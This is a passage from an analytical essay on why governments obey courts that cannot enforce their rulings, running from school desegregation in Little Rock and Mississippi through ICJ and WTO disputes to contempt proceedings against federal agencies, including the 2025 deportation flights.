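Eisenhower seems to have sent troops partly because he believed in the courts' authority and partly because he was concerned for the authority of his own government. His public reasons may not have been his real ones, but a wish to desegregate schools cannot explain the decision. He disapproved of the *Brown* ruling, as History Matters points out, and in July he had told reporters that he could not imagine sending troops to enforce a federal court's orders. Faubus therefore had some reason to expect that he would get away with defying the court. By 24 September, the governor had obstructed a federal court and a mob had ignored a presidential proclamation, in front of the world's press. Eisenhower's troops then determined who entered the building, as a realist would expect.

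### *Cooper v. Aaron*

Eight of the nine students completed the school year. In February 1958 the school board asked the district court for a delay of two and a half years, and in June the judge agreed, citing "chaos, bedlam and turmoil" at the school. vLex's *Cooper v. Aaron* reports that an appeals court reversed him in August and that the Supreme Court hurried to hear the case on 11 September. At the Court's invitation, the federal government's lawyer argued against the delay. The justices ruled against the board on 12 September and published their full opinion on 29 September.

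The justices blamed the disorder on the governor and legislature, and ruled that officials could not use it to postpone the students' rights. All nine signed the opinion individually, which was very unusual. They also declared that the Court's interpretation of the Constitution was the supreme law of the land. Teaching American History's *Cooper v. Aaron* calls this claim novel because it implied that the Court's reading bound everyone, not only the parties to a lawsuit.

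Hardly anyone acted on this public signal, though it was about as clear as it could be. Faubus closed Little Rock's public high schools for the whole 1958–59 school year and kept winning elections. The schools reopened in August 1959, after local voters had removed three segregationists from the school board and a federal court had struck down the closure law. In 1960 only 3.2% of southern districts had any Black pupils in school with white pupils.

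The coordination explanation can account for this failure. Southern officials usually had little to fear from a fight with a Black family or a district judge, so the ruling gave them no reason to yield. They also had a rival focal point in segregation, a custom that nearly every white official expected the others to defend. The Southern Manifesto made that expectation public, much as the Court tried to do in *Cooper* for compliance with *Brown*.

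### The University of Mississippi, 1962

In January 1961 James Meredith, an Air Force veteran, applied to the all-white University of Mississippi and described himself as a "Negro citizen". Administrators moved the application deadline and rewrote the admission rules to exclude him, but never mentioned his race, according to The Hedgehog Review (2024). A federal appeals court ruled for Meredith in June 1962, and on 13 September a district judge ordered the university to enrol him.

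When Meredith came to register on 20 September, Governor Ross Barnett blocked the office entrance (HISTORY.com, *Riots erupt over desegregation of Ole Miss*). The appeals court held Barnett in contempt and threatened him with arrest and a fine of $10,000 a day, but Meredith still had not been allowed to register. Meanwhile, Barnett was bargaining by telephone with President John F. Kennedy and his brother Robert. He wanted to give way to a visible show of force, and asked for the marshals to draw their guns so that his supporters would see he had no choice.

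Federal officers brought Meredith onto the campus on Sunday 30 September and formed a line around the Lyceum, the main administration building. That night a crowd attacked the officers with bricks, firebombs and guns. Men of the Mississippi National Guard, which Kennedy had placed under federal command, arrived first but were too few. Regular soldiers began relieving the officers at about two in the morning. Two men died: Paul Guihard, a French journalist, and Ray Gunter, a 23-year-old jukebox repairman.

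The published numbers vary because sources count different groups. Today in Civil Liberties History reports 500 marshals, while the University of Mississippi's *U.S. marshals remember 1962* mentions 127. The smaller number covers only deputy marshals, and the others were mostly border patrol agents and federal prison guards sworn in for the occasion. Of the deputy marshals, 79 were injured, but BlackPast counts 166 injured federal officers in all, plus 40 soldiers and guardsmen. Kennedy called up about 23,000 troops, and about 3,000 of them put down the riot and occupied the town and campus.

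Meredith registered on 1 October, and marshals guarded him until he graduated the following August.

Kennedy said on television that night that Americans were free to disagree with the law but not to disobey it, and that he had a duty to carry out the court's orders. Like Eisenhower, he had shown little eagerness to desegregate schools, and he needed southern Democrats in Congress. Both presidents acted once a governor had openly obstructed a federal court, but neither sent soldiers to the hundreds of districts that quietly kept their schools segregated. Vanberg's prediction about visibility seems to apply to presidential support for the courts as well, since a president could ignore those districts without looking weak.

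These operations also took far too many troops to repeat everywhere. The government had used more than a thousand paratroopers to get nine students into one school, and thousands of soldiers to get one student into a university. Desegregating the whole South required a way to apply pressure with fewer resources.

### Rosenberg's explanation

Rosenberg's evidence is the share of Black children in the South who attended school with white children, which rose from 1.2% in 1963–64 to more than 91% in 1972–73. No southern state was above 5.5% in 1963–64, and none was below 80% in 1972–73. *Southern Schools*, by Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues, gives a similar starting point, with 98% of Black students still in all-Black schools in 1964.

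Cascio and colleagues assembled school district records from the years between, covering nine of the eleven southern states. They left out Mississippi and Texas because the data were incomplete.

| Autumn | Districts with any Black pupils in school with white pupils | Black pupils in all-Black schools, average district |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | One district | Nearly all |
| 1960 | 3% | Nearly all |
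| 1964 | 26% | 99% |
| 1966 | 99% | More than half |
| 1970 | Nearly all | 5% |
| 1976 | All | 3% |

These measures require little integration. In the middle column, a district counts as desegregated if even one Black child attended school with white children, and a school with a few white pupils no longer counts as all-Black.

Rosenberg attributes the change mainly to Congress. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from programmes that discriminated by race. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 then created large grants for schools with many poor children, and the South had many such schools. Federal money made up 4.6% to 11.1% of southern states' school budgets in 1963–64, and 12% to 27.8% by 1971–72. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) could now threaten a school board with a serious loss of funding, without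 sending anyone to enforce desegregation in person.

He adds that many southern towns hoped to attract industry and thought peaceful, desegregated schools would help. White support for segregation, he says, had also weakened by the late 1960s. In his view, courts could do very little before Congress acted but became useful afterward. He replies to those who blame the wording of *Brown II* that the Supreme Court had used clear and forceful language in voting and transport cases, also with little effect.

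This is the realist view with money in place of force. But many things changed in the South between 1964 and 1972, and comparing the two dates cannot separate their effects. The Civil Rights Act also let the Justice Department sue school districts itself, so the NAACP no longer had to find a willing parent and pay for each case. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought many more Black voters into the elections that chose school boards. In Vanberg's terms, this may have raised the chance that voters would side with the courts.

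### What the money bought

To isolate the effect of the money, *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) used a quirk in the formula for the new grants. For each poor child, a district received half of what its state had been spending per pupil. Two equally poor districts could therefore stand to lose different amounts because they were in different states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state spends $400 per pupil and another $300. A district where 40% of children are poor would get $80 per pupil in the first state and $60 in the second. A district where 10% are poor would get $20 in the first and $15 in the second. The poorer district would therefore get $60 more than the richer one in the first state, and $45 more in the second. If the money mattered, poor districts should have desegregated more than rich ones, and by a larger margin in the first state. Comparing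 the margins cancels out state differences that affect all districts in a state equally, and differences between poor and rich districts that are the same in every state.

The researchers found that in 1966, each additional $100 per pupil, in 2007 dollars, reduced the chance that a district had only token desegregation (less than 2% of Black pupils in desegregated schools) by a little over 8 percentage points. The districts that responded to the money mostly moved to between 2% and 6%, roughly what HEW then demanded.

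On average, a district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil to go beyond token desegregation, or 72% of what southern schools had been spending in the early 1960s. The typical district stood to gain about 20%. By this estimate, the grants would have moved a little over a quarter of districts past the token level in 1966. The estimate leaves out any effect the programme had on all districts alike, such as a general belief that resistance was over, so it may understate the grants' total effect.

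Rosenberg was therefore right that money changed behaviour, but in 1966 it produced very little integration. The jump from 26% to 99% of districts in two years also suggests that something besides the size of each grant mattered. HEW's guidelines set requirements for every district at the same time, so a school board that would have been afraid to go first could now expect its neighbours to take the same small step. That would be the kind of coordination Schelling described, although the guidelines and the money arrived together and nobody has separated their effects.

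### Whether Congress would have acted without *Brown*

If *Brown* helped to produce the Civil Rights Act, some of the credit Rosenberg gives to Congress belongs to the Court. In a familiar account, *Brown* led to the sit-ins and Freedom Rides, in which protesters challenged segregation at lunch counters and on buses, and these protests led to the Act. The historian in the Wilson Center's *Brown v. Board* found this account convincing at first but became less certain as he studied it, partly because the press paid only modest attention to civil rights in the late 1950s.

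Michael Klarman, a legal historian, also doubts that *Brown* gave the movement its critical inspiration. He proposes that the ruling made white southern voters more extreme, and that they elected politicians who promised total resistance. Those politicians met peaceful demonstrations with a brutality that shocked television viewers in the North, and northern opinion then moved Congress to pass the Act. If he is right, *Brown* still contributed to its passage by provoking white southern resistance.

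Rosenberg answers in *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes* by imagining a history in which *Brown* never happened. The civil rights movement grows anyway, and Congress passes the same laws. A southern school district then faces a state law that requires segregation and the loss of federal money if it obeys. It sues, and the Supreme Court strikes down the state law in a minor case. Rosenberg acknowledges that no such story can be proved.

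The weak point in his alternative is that Title VI prohibited discrimination in federally funded programmes but did not specify whether segregation counted. *Brown* had already settled that it did. Until 1954 the Supreme Court had held that separate schools were lawful if they were equal, so without *Brown* a segregated district could have taken the money and insisted that it was not discriminating. Congress could have prevented this by banning segregation explicitly, but even without such a ban the bill only narrowly survived a long filibuster in the Senate.

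### The standard that the money enforced

*Brown II* had left desegregation to the federal judges of the South, whom the political scientist Jack Peltason called "fifty-eight lonely men". They lived among the people they were ruling against. Skelly Wright, who ordered the desegregation of schools in New Orleans, needed police protection at his home, and in 1967 somebody bombed the house of Judge Frank Johnson's mother in Alabama. Other judges sympathised with segregation. A firmer rule from the Supreme Court would have shielded the braver judges from some of the blame and left the others less room to delay.

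A court order could give school boards the same cover. Cascio and colleagues cite Peltason's observation that even a board willing to comply with *Brown* might wait for an order so that it could tell segregationist voters it had been forced to act. Barnett had wanted the marshals to draw their guns for the same reason. An order can help an official obey by changing whom voters blame, a use of courts that Whittington would recognise.

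In 1965 HEW took its first standards from existing court orders, which required little. The courts and HEW then tightened their requirements together. A federal appeals court did so in 1966, and by 1968 HEW was telling districts to eliminate racially identifiable schools by the autumn of 1969.

The Supreme Court set its own stricter standard in *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968). The Virginia county had two schools and let families choose between them. After three years, no white child had chosen the Black school, and 85% of Black children still attended it. In some parts of the South, Black families who chose a white school faced violence or lost their jobs. The Court held that offering a choice was not enough and that school boards had to produce a plan that "promises realistically to work now".

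About half of the decline in all-Black schooling came before *Green*, while HEW was the main source of pressure. But President Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969, largely stopped threatening to cut off funds. In *Alexander v. Holmes County* (October 1969), his administration supported giving Mississippi school districts more time. The Supreme Court refused, saying that the era of "all deliberate speed" was over and that districts had to end their dual systems at once.

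Integration accelerated, though on the simplest realist account segregation should have risen or integration should at least have paused. In 1968, 72% of Black students in the average district would have had to change schools for every school to match the district's racial mix. By 1970 the figure was 25%.

Rosenberg can reply that the courts were now using tools Congress had given them. The Justice Department could still sue, and because a district could show HEW that it qualified for money by submitting a court order, disobeying a judge also put its grant at risk. The president had become less enthusiastic, but the law and the money remained. This is a good reply, but in making it Rosenberg concedes a good deal to his critics. Judges decided in 1968 and 1969 how much desegregation a district had to deliver, when the executive wanted to demand less, and the administration accepted their decision.

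Grants and court orders also affected different districts. *Paying for Progress* found that districts with larger grants at stake in 1966 were less likely to be under court order through 1970, which left judges with fewer districts to supervise. Just under half of the districts in the larger study had still not come under court supervision by 1976. In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971) the Supreme Court approved busing to mix pupils from different neighbourhoods. Most of the change in the South had happened by then, although large districts continued to desegregate noticeably afterwards.

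The most resistant places were the last to desegregate. *From Brown to busing* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2008), the published version of their district study, reports that schools in Alabama and Louisiana were still less integrated than those elsewhere in 1976. Within each state, however, the districts with the strongest history of segregationist preferences had nearly caught up with the others. The researchers suggest that this may be because more of these districts were under court supervision in the later years. Many had been willing to forgo federal money to keep their schools segregated, so it probably took a judge's order, with the Justice Department ready to enforce it, to integrate them.

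## International courts, whose parties have armies and no superior

Southern school boards eventually faced a Justice Department that could sue them and a Congress that could cut off their money. A government that loses at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague for legal disputes between states, faces nothing comparable. It keeps its own army and treasury, and no other government has authority over it. The ICJ is therefore about as close as any existing court comes to being weaker than every party before it.

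The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Two states can sign a special agreement to submit a particular dispute. A treaty can send disputes about it to the Court, as the Genocide Convention does. A state can also accept jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Lawyers call this "compulsory jurisdiction", although states choose whether to accept it and usually attach conditions. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counts 74 states that have accepted it, out of 193 UN members. The share was higher in 1947, when 34 of 57 members had accepted it, according to *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005).

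Under the UN Charter, every member promises to comply with the International Court of Justice's decisions in cases to which it is a party. If the loser breaks this promise, the winner can ask the Security Council to act, and the Council may recommend or order measures to give effect to the judgment. The Council has never done so. Each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such measures to protect itself or an ally. The Charter makes members abstain from some votes on their own disputes, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment.

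### Bakassi and Nicaragua

Cameroon and Nigeria both claimed Bakassi, a swampy peninsula on the Gulf of Guinea near rich fishing grounds and oil. Nigerian troops moved in at the end of 1993. Cameroon, the much weaker country, sued in March 1994, relying on the fact that both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Nigeria argued that the Court could not hear the case, lost that argument in 1998, and continued to defend itself on the remaining issues. Much depended on whether Britain, which then ruled Nigeria, had validly given Bakassi to German-ruled Cameroon in a 1913 treaty. In October 2002 the Court held that Britain had, and told Nigeria to withdraw.

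Nigeria at first objected to the ruling, and its troops stayed for almost four more years. But before the judgment, Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had persuaded both presidents to promise to respect it, and he then set up a joint commission to work out the details. In June 2006 the presidents signed an agreement on withdrawal, with Britain, France, Germany and the United States as witnesses. The troops left that August. Nigeria handed over the rest of the territory in 2008, despite opposition in its Senate and a mostly Nigerian population in the territory.

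Nobody forced Nigeria out, but it had reasons besides the ruling to please the witnesses. In 2005 its Western creditors had agreed to cancel about $18 billion of its debt. It is hard to tell how much the ruling added to that incentive, though without a ruling those governments would have had less reason to favor Cameroon's claim over Nigeria's.

Nicaragua also sued a stronger neighbour under compulsory jurisdiction. In April 1984 it accused the United States of mining its ports and supporting the Contras, rebels fighting its left-wing government. According to Posner and Yoo, the US secretary of state had announced three days earlier that the United States no longer accepted jurisdiction over disputes arising in Central America. The United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of any withdrawal, so the Court let the case proceed. The United States then withdrew from compulsory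 jurisdiction altogether. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by attacking Nicaragua and backing the Contras, and the United States ignored the decision.

Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. In October 1986 eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for compliance and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but it can only make recommendations. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the case.

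Nigeria had to give up a small territory, whereas the United States would have had to abandon a war that its president considered important to national security. Nicaragua also could do little to hurt the United States. In the hawk/dove game, a referee's announcement doesn't change the behavior of a party that would rather fight than yield.

### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile both claimed Picton, Lennox and Nueva, three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration by five ICJ judges, who would decide what an 1881 boundary treaty meant. The British Crown was formally the arbitrator under an older treaty, but it could only accept or reject the judges' decision. This was awkward for Argentina, which disputed Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands.

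The award of May 1977 gave Chile all three islands. Argentina cared less about the land than about the sea around it, because the islands could support a Chilean claim to waters in the Atlantic. In January 1978 Argentina's military government declared the award void. Talks failed, and that December it ordered an invasion. Argentine ships were reportedly at sea when the government called off the invasion and accepted an envoy from Pope John Paul II, Cardinal Antonio Samoré. In January 1979 both governments asked the Pope to mediate and promised not to use force.

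Like the arbitrators, the Pope had no soldiers to send, but he had religious standing in two mostly Catholic countries, both under military rulers who presented themselves as defenders of Christian civilisation. They could give way to him without seeming to give way to each other. His offer also reached both governments at the same time, so each could hold back with some confidence that the other would too.

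The Pope also had a different task from the arbitrators, who had to give a binding ruling on who owned the islands under a treaty. He could propose a bargain that traded land for sea, keep the talks private, and wait. In December 1980 he proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share rights in much of the disputed sea. Chile accepted, but the Argentine government never did.

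Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, which discredited its armed forces, and Raúl Alfonsín became its elected president in December 1983. He wanted to settle the dispute with Chile and put the terms to a referendum in November 1984, and more than 80% of voters approved them. The treaty signed that month left the islands with Chile and gave Argentina most of the disputed waters. Even then, the Argentine Senate approved it by only one vote.

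The Pope's standing probably helped to prevent a war in 1978, but it could not produce a settlement while the generals ruled. Chile received the same three islands in 1984 as in 1977, but this time Argentina got something in return, and its government had less need of a confrontation.

### What the compliance studies count

Researchers disagree about how often states obey the ICJ, partly because they define obedience differently. Garay and colleagues review the main studies. In 2004 Constanze Schulte found that states had openly and wilfully disregarded the Court's judgments in only four cases, including *Nicaragua*. Her count leaves out quiet evasion. Jones, in *Why Comply* (2012), does not count a state as noncompliant if it tried in good faith to carry out the judgment. Joan Donoghue, then a judge on the Court, estimated in 2014 that states had complied with perhaps three-quarters of its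 judgments.

Colter Paulson separated full from partial compliance. He found that states complied fully with about 80% of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and about 60% from 1987 to 2004. In the later period, they complied fully in nine of fourteen cases and partly in the other five, so the compliance rate is 64% if only full compliance counts and 100% if partial compliance is included.

Posner and Yoo divide the cases by how the Court got jurisdiction. Their figures cover judgments up to 2003.

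| Source of jurisdiction | Complied | Did not comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Treaty clause | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The rates rest on only 39 disputes, and another 53 have no compliance result. The rates also depend on the cut-off date. Nigerian troops were still in Bakassi in 2003, so a researcher looking then would have found Nigeria disobeying a judgment that it later carried out.

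All these rates leave out the disputes that states never submit. In June 2025 Cambodia asked the Court to settle parts of its border with Thailand. Thailand does not accept compulsory jurisdiction and refused to take part, and the two armies fought that July and again in December. The Court made no order that Thailand could disobey, so the refusal does not lower any compliance rate. The same selection effect is stronger here than in a national court because the Court needs a state's consent, so a state can often keep out the cases in which it would not accept a loss.

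Compliance rates also leave out disputes that states settle because they foresee what the Court would decide. Posner and Yoo point out that states may take their most sensitive disputes to the tribunals they trust most, which would make good tribunals look no better than weak ones. Comparing compliance rates therefore cannot show which court has more influence. Alter concludes in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* that researchers know surprisingly little about whether international courts make states more law-abiding.

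### Coordination or dependence

Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in anarchy*, argue that states obey international courts because rulings help them coordinate. In their view, many territorial disputes resemble the game of hawk/dove, because each state would rather give up the land than fight a war over it. Over time, states develop conventions about who should yield, such as deferring to whoever possessed a territory first. But two governments may honestly disagree about what counts as possession, or about what happened a century ago, in which case neither yields.

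A tribunal can settle such a disagreement in two ways. It can announce how the convention applies, which gives both sides a focal point. It can also investigate the facts and reveal something that changes what the parties believe. Ginsburg and McAdams open with an example from 1872, when arbitrators who could not enforce their decision told Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama*, a British-built ship that had served the Confederacy, and Britain paid. After reviewing the ICJ's whole docket, they report strong support for their theory, especially in disputes about borders, other property-like rights and diplomatic immunity. They treat the use of force as the limit of what the Court can do.

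Posner and Yoo agree that tribunals can help states avoid conflict, but they think success depends on keeping the judges answerable to the parties. They call a tribunal dependent if the disputing states choose its members for that one dispute. An arbitrator who wants more work has to find an outcome that both states prefer to a breakdown. A judge with a fixed term and compulsory jurisdiction does not need to please them, and may follow moral ideals or the interests of other states. If the losing state finds the resulting ruling intolerable, it will ignore it.

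Posner and Yoo's evidence includes the falling rates in the table and a survey of arbitrations from 1794 to 1989. The survey records compliance in 206 of 220 cases, or 94%. But it has no compliance information for another 247, and if all of those were refusals, the rate would be 44%. They also cite the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, created after the hostage crisis of 1979–81. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims, and the parties generally complied.

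Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that the claims tribunal had money set aside for its awards. The United States had frozen Iranian assets and moved part of them to a foreign bank, with instructions to pay successful claims. The tribunal therefore controlled something like a purse, and we can learn little from its record about judges who have none.

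The falling rates in the table, which Posner and Yoo compiled from the appendix to Ginsburg and McAdams's study, do not favour one theory over the other. Coordination would also predict them, because two states that sign a special agreement have both decided that they want an answer. The same judges, with the same nine-year terms, decided all three groups of cases. Posner and Yoo argue that the Court is more dependent under special agreements because dissatisfied states can stop using it, but they acknowledge that states may submit only their easier disputes this way.

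Bakassi and the Beagle Channel fit the dependence theory poorly. Nigeria obeyed a permanent court whose jurisdiction it had contested, while Argentina rejected an award from a tribunal set up by agreement for that one dispute. Two cases cannot refute a tendency, and Posner and Yoo could reply that the Beagle award failed because it fell outside what Argentina would accept. But that reply attributes the refusal to the content of the award, and the tribunal's dependence did not prevent the refusal.

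Helfer and Slaughter also use Paulson's fourteen cases, in which three of the five states that had signed special agreements complied only in part. They add that compliance is a poor measure of effectiveness. A tribunal can have a perfect record if the treaty it applies requires almost nothing, and a tribunal that applies a demanding treaty may change a good deal of behaviour even if states often disobey it.

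Helfer and Slaughter's other main objection is that the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body score highly for both independence and effectiveness on Posner and Yoo's own measures. Posner and Yoo attribute the European courts' success to Europe's unusual political unity. Helfer and Slaughter answer that the human rights court then covered 45 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. They argue that states create independent tribunals to make their promises credible, and control them less directly, such as through appointments. In *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking*, Ginsburg likewise argues that all international courts work within limits set by states, and that powerful states have more control over them.

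### Orders to governments that are fighting

The ICJ's recent cases have tested the limit that Ginsburg and McAdams identified. Several involve provisional measures, temporary orders to protect a party's rights until the final judgment. The Court held in 2001 that these orders are binding, but states have obeyed them less often than final judgments. According to Garay and colleagues, a 2023 study found that compliance was around 50% and falling as the Court took on more high-stakes cases. The Court issued ten such orders in its first fifty years and eight in the year to July 2024.

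In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar's government issued presidential directives that supposedly carried out the order, but attacks on the Rohingya continued. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine immediately. Russia openly refused, and the war was still going on when Garay and colleagues finished their article in September 2025. They also conclude that Israel did not comply with three 2024 orders about its war in Gaza, including one to halt its offensive in Rafah.

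In all three cases the government was already using force and expected to gain more from continuing than from stopping. Gambia sued Myanmar and South Africa sued Israel, but neither could threaten the country it was suing. Garay and colleagues cite research showing that weaker states increasingly turn to the Court and are slightly more likely than others to win there, but these states usually have little leverage over the loser.

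To make up for the Security Council's inaction, Garay and colleagues propose that a state's duty to obey the Court's rulings be owed to every other state, not just to the winner. Any government could then lawfully penalise a state that disobeyed, for example by suspending obligations it normally owes that state. This would be collective punishment in Hadfield and Weingast's sense, and the ruling would identify the wrong. But a legal right to punish does not give distant governments a reason to accept the losses that punishing would bring them. Many governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, beginning before the Court's order, and the invasion continued.

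### Where a powerless judge succeeds

Boundary disputes suit a court that cannot enforce its rulings. The land is often worth much less than a war would cost. Old treaties and maps leave real doubt about who owns it, so a ruling can change what both sides expect. Withdrawing from the land is a single, visible act, and a leader can tell voters that the judges left no choice.

Some boundary disputes have none of these advantages. Venezuela claims Essequibo, a region that makes up about two-thirds of Guyana and has large oil reserves off its coast. On 1 May 2025 the ICJ ordered Venezuela not to hold elections in the territory. Later that month Venezuela elected a governor for it anyway. It held the vote on its own side of the border, so it did not have to fight for the territory, and Guyana continued to govern there.

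States also disobey rulings when little is at stake for them. In 1998 the International Court of Justice told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution of Angel Breard, a Paraguayan whom police had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The US government argued that the order was not binding, and Virginia executed him. Delaying an execution would have been easier than ending a war, but Paraguay could do little in response.

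Whether states comply with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights depends partly on the remedy it orders. Posner and Yoo found only one case in which a state had fully complied with the court's decisions. Governments often paid victims at least part of what they owed, but routinely ignored orders to punish offenders or change their laws. Unlike a payment, which is over once made, a prosecution may threaten officials whose support the government needs.

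### The WTO Appellate Body

Governments can also disable a court itself. Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, a losing state could block the adoption of a ruling against it. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. States complied fully with 73% of rulings in the WTO's first years, according to figures in Helfer and Slaughter, compared with 42% under the old system, or 54% if the count starts in 1980. Posner and Yoo prefer the later starting date and say the remaining difference is not statistically significant.

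Members of the World Trade Organization had to agree unanimously on who would sit on its Appellate Body, the seven-member panel that heard appeals. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers, partly by treating its own past decisions as precedent, and blocked a reappointment in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the number of members fell below the three needed to hear an appeal, and the last member's term ended a year later. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because there is no one to hear the appeal. By early 2025 the United States had blocked a proposal to restart appointments more than eighty times, although 130 members backed it by then.

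Posner and Yoo had warned that states would turn against independent tribunals that ignored their interests, and the United States did. Yet most WTO members wanted the Appellate Body back. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and others agreed to have arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among themselves, and Britain joined them in 2025. That July, arbitrators ruled largely for the European Union against China in a dispute over patent lawsuits. The arrangement binds only the governments that have joined it, which do not include the United States.

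## When the United States government is the party that disobeys

A president cannot withdraw from the jurisdiction of the federal courts the way the United States withdrew from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. But to enforce an order against a federal agency, a judge has to rely on the same executive branch that lost the case. Presidents sent soldiers to overcome governors in Little Rock and Mississippi, but nobody can send soldiers to overcome a president.

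### Contempt findings without penalties

*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018) is the first general study of what federal judges do when a federal agency disobeys them. Parrillo and his research team searched court opinions, almost all from after 1945, and docket sheets, which list the filings in each lawsuit, from about 1990 on. They found more than 650 opinions that seriously considered contempt against an agency, and more than 1,400 lawsuits, about one a week nationwide, in which someone had started contempt proceedings. Judges made a contempt finding in only 82 cases, and higher courts overturned some of those.

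In 43 of the 82 cases, the judge imposed no penalty or only made the agency pay some of the other side's legal fees. In the other 39, judges tried to impose heavier penalties.

| Penalty | Cases in which judges tried it | Cases in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on an agency | 13 | 3 |
| Jail for an official, or a credible threat of it | 4 | 3 |
| Fine on an official | 9 | 4 |
| Fine on a government lawyer | 7 | 5 |
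| Ruling against the agency in the dispute itself | 4 | 4 |
| Professional discipline of a government lawyer | 2 | 2 |

Judges had less power over a disobedient agency than the count of 21 survivors suggests. The three fines on agencies were tiny, and nobody appealed them. No official spent more than a few hours in custody. State governments have had less protection. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld daily fines against Pennsylvania's welfare department, which paid more than $1.2 million.

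Higher courts sometimes spared federal officials from punishment at the last moment. In 1951 an appeals court came within two days of jailing the secretary of commerce, who had used every tactic he could to avoid obeying a judgment. The Supreme Court put the penalty on hold, and the winning side then settled for much less than it had won. Justice Robert Jackson objected, and the Cato Institute quotes his warning that delay would increase the "evil influence" of high officials in contempt.

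Yet the higher courts never ruled that judges lack the power to punish agencies. They nearly always blocked the penalty for some narrow reason specific to the case. Parrillo thinks this uncertainty is useful to them, since officials may fear even a remote chance of jail. Trial judges were uncertain too. Edward Korman, a judge for 26 years, said in 2011 that he did not "exactly know how to hold the FDA in contempt". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had complied shortly before the hearing.

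Many agencies gave way like this. In 1984 a judge held the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in contempt for missing a deadline to set a standard for radioactive emissions. The judge imposed no penalty and gave the agency thirty more days. The Environmental Law Institute observed in a report soon afterwards that the agency's managers took the threat of contempt personally, "even though the threat is not real". The political scientist Robert Hume interviewed about 35 current and former officials, and none admitted to openly disobeying a court. One said that the agency would back off if it expected a contempt citation.

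Parrillo's explanation is that a contempt finding shames agency officials. They work among lawyers, congressional staff, lobbyists and journalists who expect them to obey courts, and the finding publicly marks them as people who did not. This is a form of the belief explanation, but the audience is much smaller than Vanberg's electorate, and an official's colleagues can think less of her over a ruling that voters never hear about.

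Parrillo also described two ways shame could stop working. Shame depends on a general impression that disobedience is rare, so frequent contempt findings could weaken it. And if the parties grew far enough apart, an official's own party might see nothing shameful in being held in contempt by a judge from the other party. The second Trump administration tested both predictions seven years after he published them.

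### The planes that did not turn back

On 14 March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport Venezuelans whom officials accused of gang membership. Lawyers sued the next day before James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington. According to Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry* (2026), he called a hearing and asked whether any flights were imminent. Two planes took off during a break in the hearing, while the government's lawyer was checking. Boasberg orally ordered officials to turn the planes around, then issued a written order. The planes continued to El Salvador, where the passengers were taken to a notorious prison. Most of the men deported this way had no apparent criminal record, according to CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*.

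The government denies that it disobeyed, and its argument relies on differences between what Boasberg said in court and what he wrote afterwards. Cole (2026) reports in *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials* that Boasberg demanded at the hearing that the planes turn around, but only the written order forbade handing the men to El Salvador. In 2025 one appeals judge found the order too ambiguous to violate, and another found a clear violation. The Supreme Court lifted the order that April because the migrants had sued in the wrong court, but the government had to obey it until then.

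Later that month Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. Over the following year, appeals panels stopped his inquiry four times, each time by the votes of two judges Trump had appointed. The full appeals court let him resume in November 2025. The government named Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, as the official who had decided not to bring the planes back. Boasberg called two lawyers to testify. One, Erez Reuveni, had left the Justice Department and alleged that a senior official there had told colleagues the administration intended to ignore court orders. The appeals court stopped the testimony before it began.

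In April 2026 a panel voted two to one to end the inquiry for good, calling it an intrusion into national security decisions. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, arguing that courts punish contempt to preserve the law, not to satisfy a judge's vanity. The full court reheard the case on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reports that judges often seemed deeply sceptical of the government. The government's lawyer said that only a prosecutor may investigate crimes. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that he also argued Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on. The Justice Department, which was trying to end the inquiry, would then normally decide whether to prosecute her. The inquiry was still stuck in early December, according to *A Critical Showdown This Week*, an article about a similar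 dispute in Chicago by the left-leaning outlet Talking Points Memo.

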